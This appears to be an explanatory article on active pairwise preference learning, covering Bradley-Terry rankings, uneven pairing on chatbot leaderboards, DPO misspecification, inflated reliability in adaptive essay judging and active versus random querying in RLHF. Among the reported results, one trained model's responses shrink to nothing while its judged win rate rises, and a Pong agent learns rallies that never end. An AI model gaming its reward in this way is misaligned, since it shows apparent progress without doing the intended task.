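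Voting theorists call a ranking by average win rate the Borda count, after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the condition above to Zermelo. Tang and colleagues prove that the ranking result also holds when some items appear more often than others, as long as the two items in each comparison are drawn independently. In the limit of infinite data, the result holds even if one item is compared a hundred times as often as another, but it can fail if items face different opponents.

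Whether the Borda count is the right target is a separate question. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours widely acceptable answers over those a narrow majority loves, which critics say rewards blandness. The Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the pool. A language model may produce many paraphrases of one answer, and each paraphrase adds a similar opponent, which raises the average win rate of the answers that beat it.

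Tang and colleagues give an example in which uneven pairing reverses a ranking although there is no cycle. Five players have a clear order from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and a better player does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. Player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of games. But the only games are these, all equally common:

| Game | Win rate of the first player |
|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 99% |
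| 2 against 4 | 70% |
| 4 against 5 | 51% |
| 3 against 5 | 99% |

Player 3 plays only player 5, the weakest player, and wins nearly every time, which puts its score 4.60 above player 5's. Player 2 would also beat player 5 in 99% of games, but they never meet. Player 2's score comes from beating player 4, who is barely better than player 5, so it ends up only 0.89 above player 5's. The fitted model therefore ranks player 3 far above player 2, even with infinitely many games. After 10,000 simulated games, the two players' error bars were far from overlapping.

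The same thing happens with the five people and three colours. If the remaining comparisons are split equally between red against green and blue against green, blue overtakes red in the fitted ranking once more than half of all comparisons are between red and blue. A learner looking for close contests could easily choose that many. It would then find the majority's favourite but model the other comparisons poorly. At the crossover, the fitted model gives blue an 80% chance of beating green, although only 60% of people prefer blue to green.

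Real platforms pair items unevenly. According to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), Chatbot Arena's published method chooses pairs actively and then fits Bradley-Terry scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that, between January and March 2025, some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the smaller company Reka exceeded 3.3%. Unequal rates alone need not distort the ranking, but strong models also met each other more often than they would have if the two models in each battle had been drawn independently. Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between the two models' scores.

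The opponents and the questions also change over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 205 models that the Arena had almost stopped sampling without announcing it. The paper also simulated four models on two kinds of task, where one model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. If users move from the first kind to the second after a model has left, that model's score still reflects the old questions. The simulations showed that such departures can distort the whole ranking.

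### A learner that locks in its own ranking

In those examples, someone else chose the pairs, but a learner that chooses its own pairs can create the imbalance itself. Suppose judges compare three items and prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. The target distribution contains each pair equally often.

Random sampling gives roughly equal numbers of each pair. The average win rates are 55% for A, 50% for B and 45% for C, so the best fit ranks them in that order, with a gap of 0.134 between neighbouring scores. Its predictions are all close to 50%, and it wrongly predicts that A beats C more often than not. Log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each actual outcome, is 0.689. Always predicting 50% would score 0.693, and predicting the true rates would score 0.632.

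Suppose the learner now uses uncertainty sampling, which here means querying the pair with the closest scores. A few early answers have left the scores close together in the order A, B, C. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it can never be the smallest, and the learner never queries A and C again. To remove chance from the calculation, assume the answers arrive in exactly the true proportions. The gaps between A and B and between B and C then each grow to log(7/3), or about 0.85. This puts A and C 1.69 apart, so the model gives A an 84% chance of beating C.

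| | True rate | Fit to equal numbers of each pair | Fit to the closest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 53% | 70% |
| B beats C | 70% | 53% | 70% |
| A beats C | 40% | 57% | 84% |
| Log loss over all pairs | 0.632 | 0.689 | 0.802 |

The active learner's loss is higher than that of a coin toss. More answers can't reduce it, because they all concern pairs that the model already predicts correctly. They can't reveal the error either, because two adjustable gaps can match two win rates exactly, just as a straight line can pass through two groups of points.

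The ranking depends on where the learner starts. Three orders can lock in:

| Starting order | Pair it stops querying | Predicted | True | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A beats C | 84% | 40% | 0.802 |
| B, C, A | B beats A | 78% | 30% | 0.804 |
| C, A, B | C beats B | 78% | 30% | 0.804 |

In each of these orders, judges usually prefer an item to the one just below it, so their answers confirm the order. The other three orders don't last. If the learner starts with C, B, A, for example, judges prefer B to C and A to B, and the learner soon switches to one of the orders in the table. Any of the three items can finish first, depending on a few early answers. Under random sampling, A finishes first once there are enough answers, whatever order the learner starts with.

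With real answers, an unlucky run could switch the learner from one order to another. Chance could also leave one gap too wide, in which case the learner would keep querying the other pair and might never return to correct the mistake.

This trap affects uncertainty sampling more than active querying in general. Expected information gain also depends on how precisely each gap has been estimated, and the uncertainty in the A–C gap combines the uncertainties in the A–B and B–C gaps. After equal, large numbers of answers about A–B and B–C, the expected information gain is about 25% higher for a question about A–C than for another question about either of those pairs. The learner would therefore query A–C, C would usually win, and the estimated gaps would shrink. The learner would then query the three pairs about equally often and finish near the best fit.

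### Pair frequencies in language-model training

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the response the annotator chose relative to the rejected one. The implicit Bradley-Terry score of a response is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. The language model can therefore represent only the scores that some setting of its parameters would produce.

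*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that even if the annotators' choices fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, the language model may be unable to represent the true scores. DPO then finds the nearest scores the model can represent, and which scores count as nearest depends on how often each pair was compared.

The example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0, all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. The true rewards rank both of these responses above the third, but no value of θ makes both more likely than the third.

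Suppose annotators compare only the first and third responses and prefer the first 73% of the time. With β set to 1, DPO matches this rate by raising θ to 1. The first response then has a probability of 67%, while the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9%. The average reward drops to 0.85, below that of the starting model. This happens even if nothing is wrong with the annotators' answers and the number of answers is unlimited.

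If annotators instead compare mainly the first and second responses, θ falls and the best response becomes the most likely. Equal numbers of all three pairs also lead to the right choice. The preference reverses once comparisons of the first and third responses make up more than about 65% of the data, if the other two pairs are equally common.

Gopalan and colleagues take these frequencies as given and do not test a query rule. In their example, the first–third and second–third pairs tie for closest. A learner that queried the closest pair, and split its queries evenly between these two, would still favour the best response. The example shows that pair frequencies can reverse a preference, but it doesn't show that every active rule will choose frequencies that do this.

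Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to each response's implicit score. The correction is restricted to the part of the reward that the language model can't act on. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference data set and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Both methods used the same kind of training data, so the gain is evidence for the new loss function but is little evidence of how much the choice of pairs matters in practice.

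Gopalan and colleagues note that training against a separate reward model would have raised the average reward in the example if the reward model was accurate. But Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that a model whose rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features can score one response above another that every annotator prefers. The model uses the same weights for every comparison, so the weights that better fit the most common kinds of pair may rank a unanimous pair wrongly.

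Choosing pairs unevenly can also stop a judge's biases from cancelling out. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, consider language models that stand in for human annotators. Suppose such a judge favours the longer answer 10 percentage points more often than people do in half of all comparisons, and 10 points less often in the other half. If the two halves contain similar differences in length, the errors cancel and the reward model learns the right value for length. But if a query rule draws 80% of its pairs from the first half, the judge favours longer answers by 6 points more than people do on average, and the reward model overvalues length. Checking the judge on a random sample beforehand would not rule this out, because the errors cancel until the query rule changes the mix of pairs.

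### How much does the Bradley-Terry assumption save?

An active learner could avoid these problems by not assuming a model at all. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, propose a method that estimates average win rates directly. To find the best ten of a set of items, it works as follows:

1. It compares each undecided item with an opponent drawn at random from all the others.
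2. It updates the item's share of wins and the margin of error around it.
3. When the margins show that an item belongs in the top ten, or that it doesn't, the method stops testing that item.
4. It repeats these steps until no undecided items remain.

The method chooses which items need more comparisons but draws their opponents at random. Every item therefore faces the same mix of opponents, so its share of wins estimates its Borda score even if no set of scores fits the probabilities for individual pairs. In the three-item example, the method would correctly rank A, B and C by their average win rates of 55%, 50% and 45%.

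Active querying keeps its advantage even when opponents are chosen at random. If n items have average win rates about 1/n apart, Heckel and colleagues' method needs on the order of n² comparisons to find the top group, ignoring logarithmic factors, while random pairing needs about n³. The method drops items far from the cut-off early and uses the remaining comparisons on items whose place is still uncertain.

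Heckel and colleagues prove that assuming Bradley-Terry when it is true further reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as no item is almost certain to beat another. Their bound applies even to a learner that knows the exact formula linking scores to probabilities. It does not hold when comparisons are nearly deterministic, because ranking then becomes a sorting problem. In that case, finding the best of n items can take about n log n comparisons with a sorting method and n² log n with Heckel and colleagues' method, a thousandfold difference for 1,000 items.

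Heckel and colleagues also tested what happens when the Bradley-Terry assumption fails. They started with ten items whose win probabilities fitted the model and replaced a growing fraction of those probabilities with random numbers. Two active methods that rely on structure in the probabilities needed many more comparisons and often failed to find the best item, even when the departure from the model was small. The method based on average win rates kept working. Replacing probabilities with random numbers is a crude way to break the model, and the researchers acknowledge that the other two methods were not designed for it.

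The evidence from real games is more favorable to simple scores. Tang and colleagues compared several rating systems on the eight data sets for which Bradley-Terry had been rejected. Elo, best known from chess, keeps one score per player and raises the winner's score by more when the win was less expected. Elo2k gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles. The pairwise method keeps a separate win rate for every pair of players. The table shows each method's average log loss in predicting the next game from the games before it.

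| Data | Games per player | Elo | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Elo or a similar system with one skill score per player had the lowest loss on seven of the eight data sets. The exception was Hearthstone, a card game with only 27 types of deck in the data. Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss into two parts, the loss of the best fit the system could have reached and the extra loss from not knowing that fit in advance. A richer system reduces the first part but increases the second, so it does better only when there are many games per player. In their simulations, the richer systems overtook Elo as the data grew denser. For chatbots, richer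 systems could improve little on Elo however many votes there were, because the best Elo2k fit was hardly better than the best Bradley-Terry fit.

A model can therefore fail a statistical test and still predict well, and with few comparisons per item, Bradley-Terry may be the best choice. But the study scored each system on the games the matchmaking produced. Strong players usually met strong players, both in the games that set the ratings and in the games that tested them. The active learner with three items would also score well by this standard, because its log loss on the two pairs it keeps querying is 0.611, compared with 0.669 for the fit to equal numbers of every pair.

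## Does adaptive pairing make rankings look more reliable than they are?

A learner that chooses its own pairs can get stuck on a bad ranking when no set of scores fits the judges' preferences. Even when the Bradley-Terry model is right, choosing pairs adaptively can make a ranking look far more reliable than it is. Most of the evidence comes from schools, where examiners have used adaptive pairing to assess pupils' work.

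In comparative judgement, a judge reads two essays and picks the better one, instead of marking each against a list of criteria. A judge's strictness doesn't matter, because the same standard applies to both essays. A Bradley-Terry model then turns many such choices into a single scale. Adaptive comparative judgement also chooses the pairs, using uncertainty sampling to match essays whose estimated scores are close.

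*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a 2009 trial in which 28 judges compared 357 design and technology portfolios. The first round paired portfolios at random. The next three matched portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, the software estimated scores and looked for pairs about 0.67 apart, a gap at which the better portfolio should win two times in three. Such a comparison carries almost 90% as much information as an even match.

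The judges made 3,416 comparisons, covering less than 6% of the possible pairs, and the software reported a reliability of 0.95. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays. Advocates of the method argued that conventional marking often couldn't reach reliabilities that high.

### What the reliability figure measures

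These figures are values of the scale separation reliability, or SSR:

SSR = (V − E) / V.

V is the variance of the estimated scores across essays, and E is the average of their squared standard errors. V includes both real differences between essays and estimation error, so V − E estimates the variance due to real differences. In the 2009 trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67. That makes V about 8.9 and E about 0.45, so (V − E)/V is about 0.95.

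In a simulation, researchers know the true scores and can check this estimate against the true reliability, which *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) defines as the squared correlation between the true and estimated scores. In a real assessment nobody knows the true scores, and examiners rely on the SSR. They typically also use it to decide when to stop judging, as De Vrindt, Van den Noortgate and Debeer (2022) point out in *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments*. An inflated SSR can therefore lead them to stop too early.

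Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment tested the statistic by simulation in 2015. Bramley and Wheadon (2015) report in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* that adaptive pairing could push it above 0.8 even when the data were random. A correct statistic would be close to zero, because random data have no order to find. De Vrindt and colleagues cite another of Bramley's results, that an assessment with a true reliability of 0.70 can be expected to have a reported reliability of 0.95.

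### How early luck turns into a scale

Suppose four essays, A, B, C and D, are equally good and the judges decide by tossing a coin. In the first round, A beats B and C beats D. An adaptive scheme then pairs A with C, the two winners, and B with D, the two losers. If A and B win, A has two wins, B and C have one each, and D has none.

An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would give an infinitely high score to an essay that has never lost, so the software usually adjusts the win counts slightly towards the middle. With a common setting, two wins out of two count as 1.7 and no wins out of two count as 0.3. The fitted scores are then 1.73 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1.73 for D. The model gives A a 97% chance of beating D, although the two have never been compared and the true chance is 50%.

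Under this scheme, one essay always finishes with two wins and another with none, however the coins fall. Averaged over all outcomes, the variance of the fitted scores is 1.44, although the true variance is zero. If the second round gave each essay a new opponent at random, the variance of the fitted scores would be 1.16, because first-round winners would sometimes lose to first-round losers and all four essays could finish level.

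With more essays and more rounds, the adaptive scheme preserves this spread:

1. Essays with lucky starts mostly meet each other, because their estimated scores are close.
2. Each wins about half of these matches. The model predicts this for essays with equal scores, so the results give no reason to lower the whole group.
3. Matches between lucky and unlucky essays would show that the groups are equally good, but the scheme avoids them because it expects one-sided results.
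4. Each even match still counts as highly informative, so the standard errors keep shrinking.

The last step makes the SSR so high. An even match adds 0.25 units of information, so after 20 of them an essay's squared standard error is about 1/(20 × 0.25), or 0.2, if we treat its opponents' scores as known. A spread produced entirely by luck, with a variance of only 1, gives an SSR of 0.8. With random opponents, 20 coin tosses per essay would produce scores with a variance of about 0.2, so the SSR would be close to zero, as it should be.

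Early luck can also distort the ranking when essays differ in quality. De Vrindt and colleagues describe a weak essay that happens to be compared with other weak essays first and wins several times. The software then pairs it with strong essays, which is a poor use of the judges' time, and its score may take several more comparisons to come down.

Adaptive pairing can inflate reliability even when the model is correct. If judges toss coins to choose between equal essays, the results fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, with all the scores equal. The inflation should therefore fade as comparisons accumulate, unlike the error that remains when a wrong model converges to a bad fit. Rangel-Smith and Lynch found that the inflation did fade in their 2018 simulations, which Kimbell summarises. The bias was largest in the first ten rounds, and adaptive pairing caused more of it when the judges were inconsistent.

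A wrong model can also make the SSR overstate reliability. According to *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, this can happen when judges disagree about what makes an essay good, so that no single set of scores fits all their judgments.

### A test with real essays

Bramley and Sylvia Vitello then looked for the same inflation in real judgements. They used 150 essays from a 2014 GCSE English Language paper, an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16. One panel of experienced markers judged adaptively chosen pairs, and another judged random pairs.

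To measure the inflation, they also had judges compare every possible pair within a subset of the essays. With every pair compared, the choice of pairs could not stretch the scale. The difference between the spread of these scores and the spread of the adaptive scores for the same essays therefore shows how much the adaptive scheme had stretched them. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher later compared both sets of scores with the pupils' other English results.

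| | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 18 | 16 |
| Judgements per essay | 14.4 | 13.4 |
| Reported reliability | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Reliability after correcting the scale | 0.84 | not needed |
| Correlation with English coursework | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Correlation with English Literature GCSE | 0.58 | 0.61 |

An early version of the study, Vitello and Bramley (2017), *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, gave 0.82 and 0.70 instead of 0.84 and 0.72. Correcting the reliability from 0.97 to 0.84 raises error's share of the variance in scores from 3% to 16%. If the standard errors are the same in both calculations, the adaptive scale was more than twice as wide as it should have been.

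The correlations with outside measures also suggest that the reported reliability is too high. Random error weakens the correlation between a set of scores and anything else, so that the correlation is proportional to the square root of the scores' reliability. If the adaptive scores really had a reliability of 0.97 and measured the same quality as the random-pair scores, their correlations should have been about 16% higher than those of the random-pair scores, at 0.66 and 0.71. Instead, they were lower. Benton and Gallacher conclude that such a large gain in reliability isn't credible without a gain in prediction. Even the corrected reliability of 0.84 would imply correlations of 0.62 and 0.66.

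These results don't show that random pairs gave the better ranking. The coursework and literature results covered only 128 and 121 pupils, so each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, and the differences between the two methods are no larger than that. The two panels may also have valued different things in an essay. Vitello and Bramley found the same slight advantage for random pairs when they used the principal examiner's marks, but that comparison involved the same two panels. For the same reason, the remaining gap between 0.84 and 0.72 is weak evidence that adaptive pairing helped. A better test would assign judges to the two methods at random and repeat the comparison with several panels.

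Another way to check a reported reliability is to have two separate panels rank the same work. If both measure the same quality with a reliability of 0.95, their scores should correlate at about 0.95. Kimbell describes a study of International Baccalaureate essays on the theory of knowledge in which the SSR was 0.95 but the panels' rankings correlated at only 0.64. In two studies of mathematics that used the same pairing software, the SSR was about 0.9 and the panels correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, so there was little sign of inflation. Judges probably agree more about mathematics than about essays, so part of the gap in the essay study may be real disagreement between the panels.

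### Pairing essays less closely

The company that ran the software accepted the criticism. Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended pairing essays 1.5 to 2.5 points apart on the Bradley-Terry scale instead of 0.67. They also advised against trusting the SSR before 15 rounds with a 1.5-point gap, or 12 rounds with a 2.5-point gap. Kimbell reports that Bramley thought a gap of 1.5 sensible and agreed that 15 rounds would then remove the bias.

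Widening the gap between paired essays loses much of the benefit of choosing pairs. At a gap of 1.5, the better essay should win 82% of the time, and each comparison gives about 60% as much information as an even match. At 2.5, it gives only 28%. Bramley asked whether adaptive pairing was still worthwhile, since random pairs give a secure result with a few more rounds. Kimbell replied that the degree of adaptivity can be adjusted, and that in the 2018 simulations adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability up to ten rounds sooner when the judges discriminated well.

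The software's current owner also acknowledges, in RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, that the inflation was real and led to changes in the pairing rule. But it now advises customers to plan for around ten comparisons per item, watch the SSR as judging proceeds, and add more only if the SSR is still below its target, which is 0.8 for important decisions. Ten is fewer than Rangel-Smith and Lynch wanted before anyone relied on the SSR. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* recommends 41 per item, based on simulations with random pairs.

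Delaying the adaptive phase is another option. Some schemes add randomness to the first pairings, so that chance in the early results has less influence on which essays are compared. This usually requires extra comparisons. De Vrindt and colleagues instead choose the early pairs partly by how similar the texts are, which software can measure before any judging, and gradually give more weight to the estimated scores. In their simulations, this reduced the inflation and produced accurate scores with fewer judgements.

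### Correcting the scores afterwards

Examiners could also keep the adaptive pairs and change how they estimate the scores. The usual adjustment, which turned two wins into 1.7 in the four-essay example, depends on the share of matches an essay has won. Hamilton and Tawn (2024) show in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* that this adjustment works well with random pairs but leaves substantial bias with adaptive ones.

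The formula suggests why. Suppose a top essay has won 12 of its 20 matches against other top essays. The usual adjustment removes only 0.06 of a win, because a 60% record looks close to average. One of the alternatives that Hamilton and Tawn tested uses the essay's predicted chance of beating every other essay, including those it never met. If that chance averages 90%, the adjustment removes 0.24 of a win, four times as much. It therefore makes larger corrections to the scores that adaptive pairing tends to push too far from the average.

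They simulated assessments of 100 essays over 20 rounds, with three distributions of quality. Of the four adjustments they compared, only this one was effective against the bias under Swiss-tournament pairing. They also propose a bootstrap correction, which estimates the bias from repeated simulated or resampled data and subtracts it. This removed most of the bias whichever adjustment they started from. But the simulated judges all followed the Bradley-Terry model, so these results don't show how well either correction works when the model is wrong.

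### A Bayesian version

A Bayesian model includes a prior assumption about how widely the scores are spread, which keeps a few early wins from stretching the scale too far. If the prior and the Bradley-Terry model are both right, the learner's uncertainty needs no correction for adaptive pairing, because the choice of each pair depends only on answers the model has already used.

In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) prove that the estimated ranking converges to the true one under adaptive pairing. Their proof assumes that Bradley-Terry holds and that every pair keeps appearing in a fixed minimum share of the comparisons. Query rules that always choose the pair that looks best can violate the second assumption. After 450 comparisons among 15 items, the rule based on picking the most uncertain pair had covered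 only 49% of the 105 possible pairs.

Choosing a fifth of the pairs at random raised this to 72% and satisfied the condition for the proof. But the rankings were about as accurate, or slightly more accurate, without the random pairs. The judges in those simulations followed Bradley-Terry, so the simulations couldn't show the problem that a cycle of preferences creates.

The method also worked well with noisy answers. With ten items, 100 comparisons and moderate noise, about two of the 45 pairs ended up in the wrong order, whether or not 30% of the answers were replaced with coin tosses. At the highest noise level, no rule reached that accuracy, even without coin tosses. Coin tosses favour no item, so they move every win rate towards 50% without changing which item is better. A judge with cyclic preferences, or one who favours long essays, would be a harder test.

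Jayasinghe and colleagues also propose a replacement for the SSR, called posterior separation reliability:

PSR = 1 − (average remaining variance of each item's score) / (variance of the items' estimated scores).

The PSR should be more conservative than the SSR. Suppose the true scores have a variance of 1 and the learner's posterior variance for each score is 0.2. If the learner is well calibrated, the true reliability is 0.8. The estimated scores are pulled towards the mean, so their variance is only 0.8 and the PSR is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75. In the simulations, the PSR rose as the rankings became more accurate. But the study doesn't compare it with the true reliability, so whether adaptive pairing can inflate it remains untested.

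### Error bars on model leaderboards

Chatbot Arena also chooses which pairs to compare and uses Bradley-Terry scores. Early luck should matter much less on such a leaderboard, where models can average 26,000 comparisons each, compared with about 14 per essay in the GCSE study. It should matter more for a newly added model with few votes, whose situation is closer to an essay's.

For established models, the greater danger is that the error bars are narrow but centered on the wrong value. If Bradley-Terry is right, that many comparisons can reduce the standard error to about 0.012 for a model's score and about 0.018 for the gap between two models. But the 37% stretch that Bakshi and colleagues found between versions of one model would shift a gap of 0.2 by four standard errors, if the estimate rests mainly on votes between the two.

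Statisticians can calculate standard errors that don't assume the model is right, but these measure how much the fitted scores would vary if the voting were repeated with the same mix of pairs. They don't measure how much the scores would change with a different mix.

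## Does uncertainty-driven feedback beat random feedback when training language models?

Researchers were already choosing comparisons by uncertainty when they first trained large neural networks on human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught simulated robots and Atari players by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which behaviour they preferred. They fitted a reward model to the answers and used it to steer the training. To choose the pairs, they fitted three reward models to different random resamples of the answers so far, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most.

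The team also ran ablations, which remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. When they chose queries at random instead of by disagreement, performance improved on some tasks, and the team reported that querying by disagreement "actually impairs performance" there. The answers in these ablations, 700 per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game, came from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so human inconsistency can't explain the losses. But each curve averages only three to five runs, and the team called its measure of uncertainty a crude approximation.

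In another ablation, the team collected every comparison at the start of training, which clearly hurt performance. The reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies never ended. An agent's behaviour changes as it trains, so early clips stop resembling the behaviour that the reward model has to evaluate.

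Later work on simulated control also found that the choice of pairs has a limited or variable effect. *LEMUR* (2026) reports that picking the most uncertain pairs, again from a pool ten times as large as needed, gave a modest gain, and that the amount of behaviour each query covers had a larger effect. The thesis *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* investigates why the 2017 results were mixed and finds that the benefit depends strongly on the environment and task.

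### A direct test on language models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compares active querying with random sampling in online direct preference optimisation (DPO). In online DPO, the language model keeps writing new responses during training and a judge compares them, so the comparisons reflect the model's current behaviour.

Oh and colleagues tested four models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B) on three tasks (harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions), with 10,000 examples per task from public preference data. They first trained each model on the preferred responses, then ran 625 steps of online DPO in batches of 64. Both methods could use the same number of labels, and each result is the average of three runs.

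The judges were three reward models and three sizes of GPT-5. Among the reward models, DeBERTa is small and weak, Skywork is much stronger, and Beaver specialises in safety. The judge that labelled the pairs also scored the outcome by comparing the trained model's responses with those of the same model before DPO, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. Oh and colleagues separately measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

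Their query rule has two stages:

1. It ranks prompts by entropy, estimated from how improbable the model finds its own responses, and keeps the prompts with the highest values.
2. Among the responses to those prompts, it picks the pairs with the largest predicted gap in score, using the scores implicit in DPO.

The first stage selects prompts where the model is unsure what to write, but the second selects pairs where it is most confident about which response is better, which is the opposite of uncertainty sampling. In 2024, Muldrew and colleagues proposed combining entropy with the predicted gap between the two responses. Shen and colleagues describe that proposal as favouring the largest gaps, while *CoAct* (2026) implements it by choosing the smallest. Oh and colleagues therefore tested only one hybrid rule, and they acknowledge that others might behave differently.

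Across 27 combinations of task, judge and model, random sampling had the higher average win rate in 17. It was ahead in all six that used a GPT-5 judge:

| Task | Judge | Model | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
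| Instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |

With three runs per method, the smaller differences could be chance. The 19-point gap for Qwen3-1.7B almost certainly isn't, because repeated runs differed by only about a point. With these judges, active querying looks worse than random sampling, though Oh and colleagues conclude that it offers little to no benefit.

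The win rates from the reward models are harder to trust. In one example, when Gemma-2B was trained with Beaver as judge, its average response shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while its win rate rose above 70%.

Active querying also took about 20 times as long as random sampling. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random sampling. The extra computing brought no consistent gain in this test, though nearly three more minutes per cycle might be worthwhile if it saved hours of people's time.

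### Did active querying prevent collapse?

Active querying's one apparent advantage was protecting fragile models. On the harmlessness task with Beaver as judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy under random sampling and nothing under active querying. With DeBERTa as judge, it lost 12.4 points under random sampling and 0.4 under active querying. But the losses under random sampling varied widely between runs. For Beaver, the reported average and spread are consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two losing almost nothing.

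Active querying didn't reliably prevent large losses. The average loss exceeded nine points in six of the 27 combinations under random sampling and in three under active querying. In two of those three, random sampling also led to losses that large. In the third, with DeBERTa judging the instruction task, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under active querying but gained 1.1 under random sampling. Three runs per combination are too few to show whether active querying lowers the risk of such losses.

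Oh and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to strong prior training, not to a wrong model. In their view, a pretrained model's responses are already so varied and relevant that a random pair is about as useful for training as a chosen one. The experiment can't separate these explanations because they did not independently vary the strength of the pretraining or how well DPO's implicit scores could match the judge's preferences. Strong pretraining would also explain a tie better than it explains the losses with GPT-5 judges.

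The second stage of the query rule may partly explain this. In DPO, the update from each pair is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gave to the judge's choice. If the model predicts a choice with 95% confidence and the judge agrees, the pair has a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a pair the model rates as equally good. A rule that picks the largest predicted gaps could therefore make the updates smaller, which would lower both the win rate and the risk of collapse. Oh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

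Large score gaps between responses can be useful when they come from a model other than the one being trained. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) used a separate reward model to score five responses to each prompt. They then chose the prompts whose predicted win probabilities varied most across pairs of responses. These prompts have some clearly better and some clearly worse responses. The reward model can clearly separate two responses even if the language model has not yet learned the difference.

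DPO on half of the prompts, chosen in this way, gave win rates 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher than DPO on a random half, on a benchmark that corrects for length. The reward model that chose the prompts also labeled them. In another test, which used UltraFeedback's own labels, the top 10% of prompts gave a win rate of 34.3%, against 32.5% for the full set. That test didn't include a random 10%, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the choice of prompts.

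*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also favours pairs with large predicted gaps in quality. It reports results at least as good as those of static baselines with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

### Query rules that beat random sampling

The clearer successes come from training reward models on fixed features. Shen and colleagues compared eight query rules, including random sampling, on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the learner chose 125 to 1,000 comparisons from a pool of about 20,000, then refitted a small neural network to all the labels so far.

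The two best rules were versions of D-optimality, which looks for the set of comparisons that best pins down all the weights in the network's last layer together. The information from one comparison is

p(1 − p) × (feature difference)²

for a single feature, where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. Uncertainty sampling looks only at p(1 − p). Suppose two nearly identical answers differ by 0.1 on the feature, while two clearly different answers differ by 1 and the model gives the better one an 80% chance. The first pair is almost an even contest, so uncertainty sampling chooses it. But it provides only about 0.0025 units of information, while the second provides 0.16, or 64 times as much.

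With many features, D-optimality also favours comparisons that differ from each other. In the experiments, both versions ranked responses more accurately than the other rules, and their results varied less across five runs. Uncertainty sampling improved most when Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts, perhaps because such pairs are less likely to be near-duplicates.

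These experiments fitted Bradley-Terry models to labels simulated with an existing reward model. That reward model gives each response a single score, so the labels contained none of the cycles or disagreements between groups that can make Bradley-Terry wrong. The small network may still have been unable to match those scores exactly, but the experiments didn't measure that misfit.

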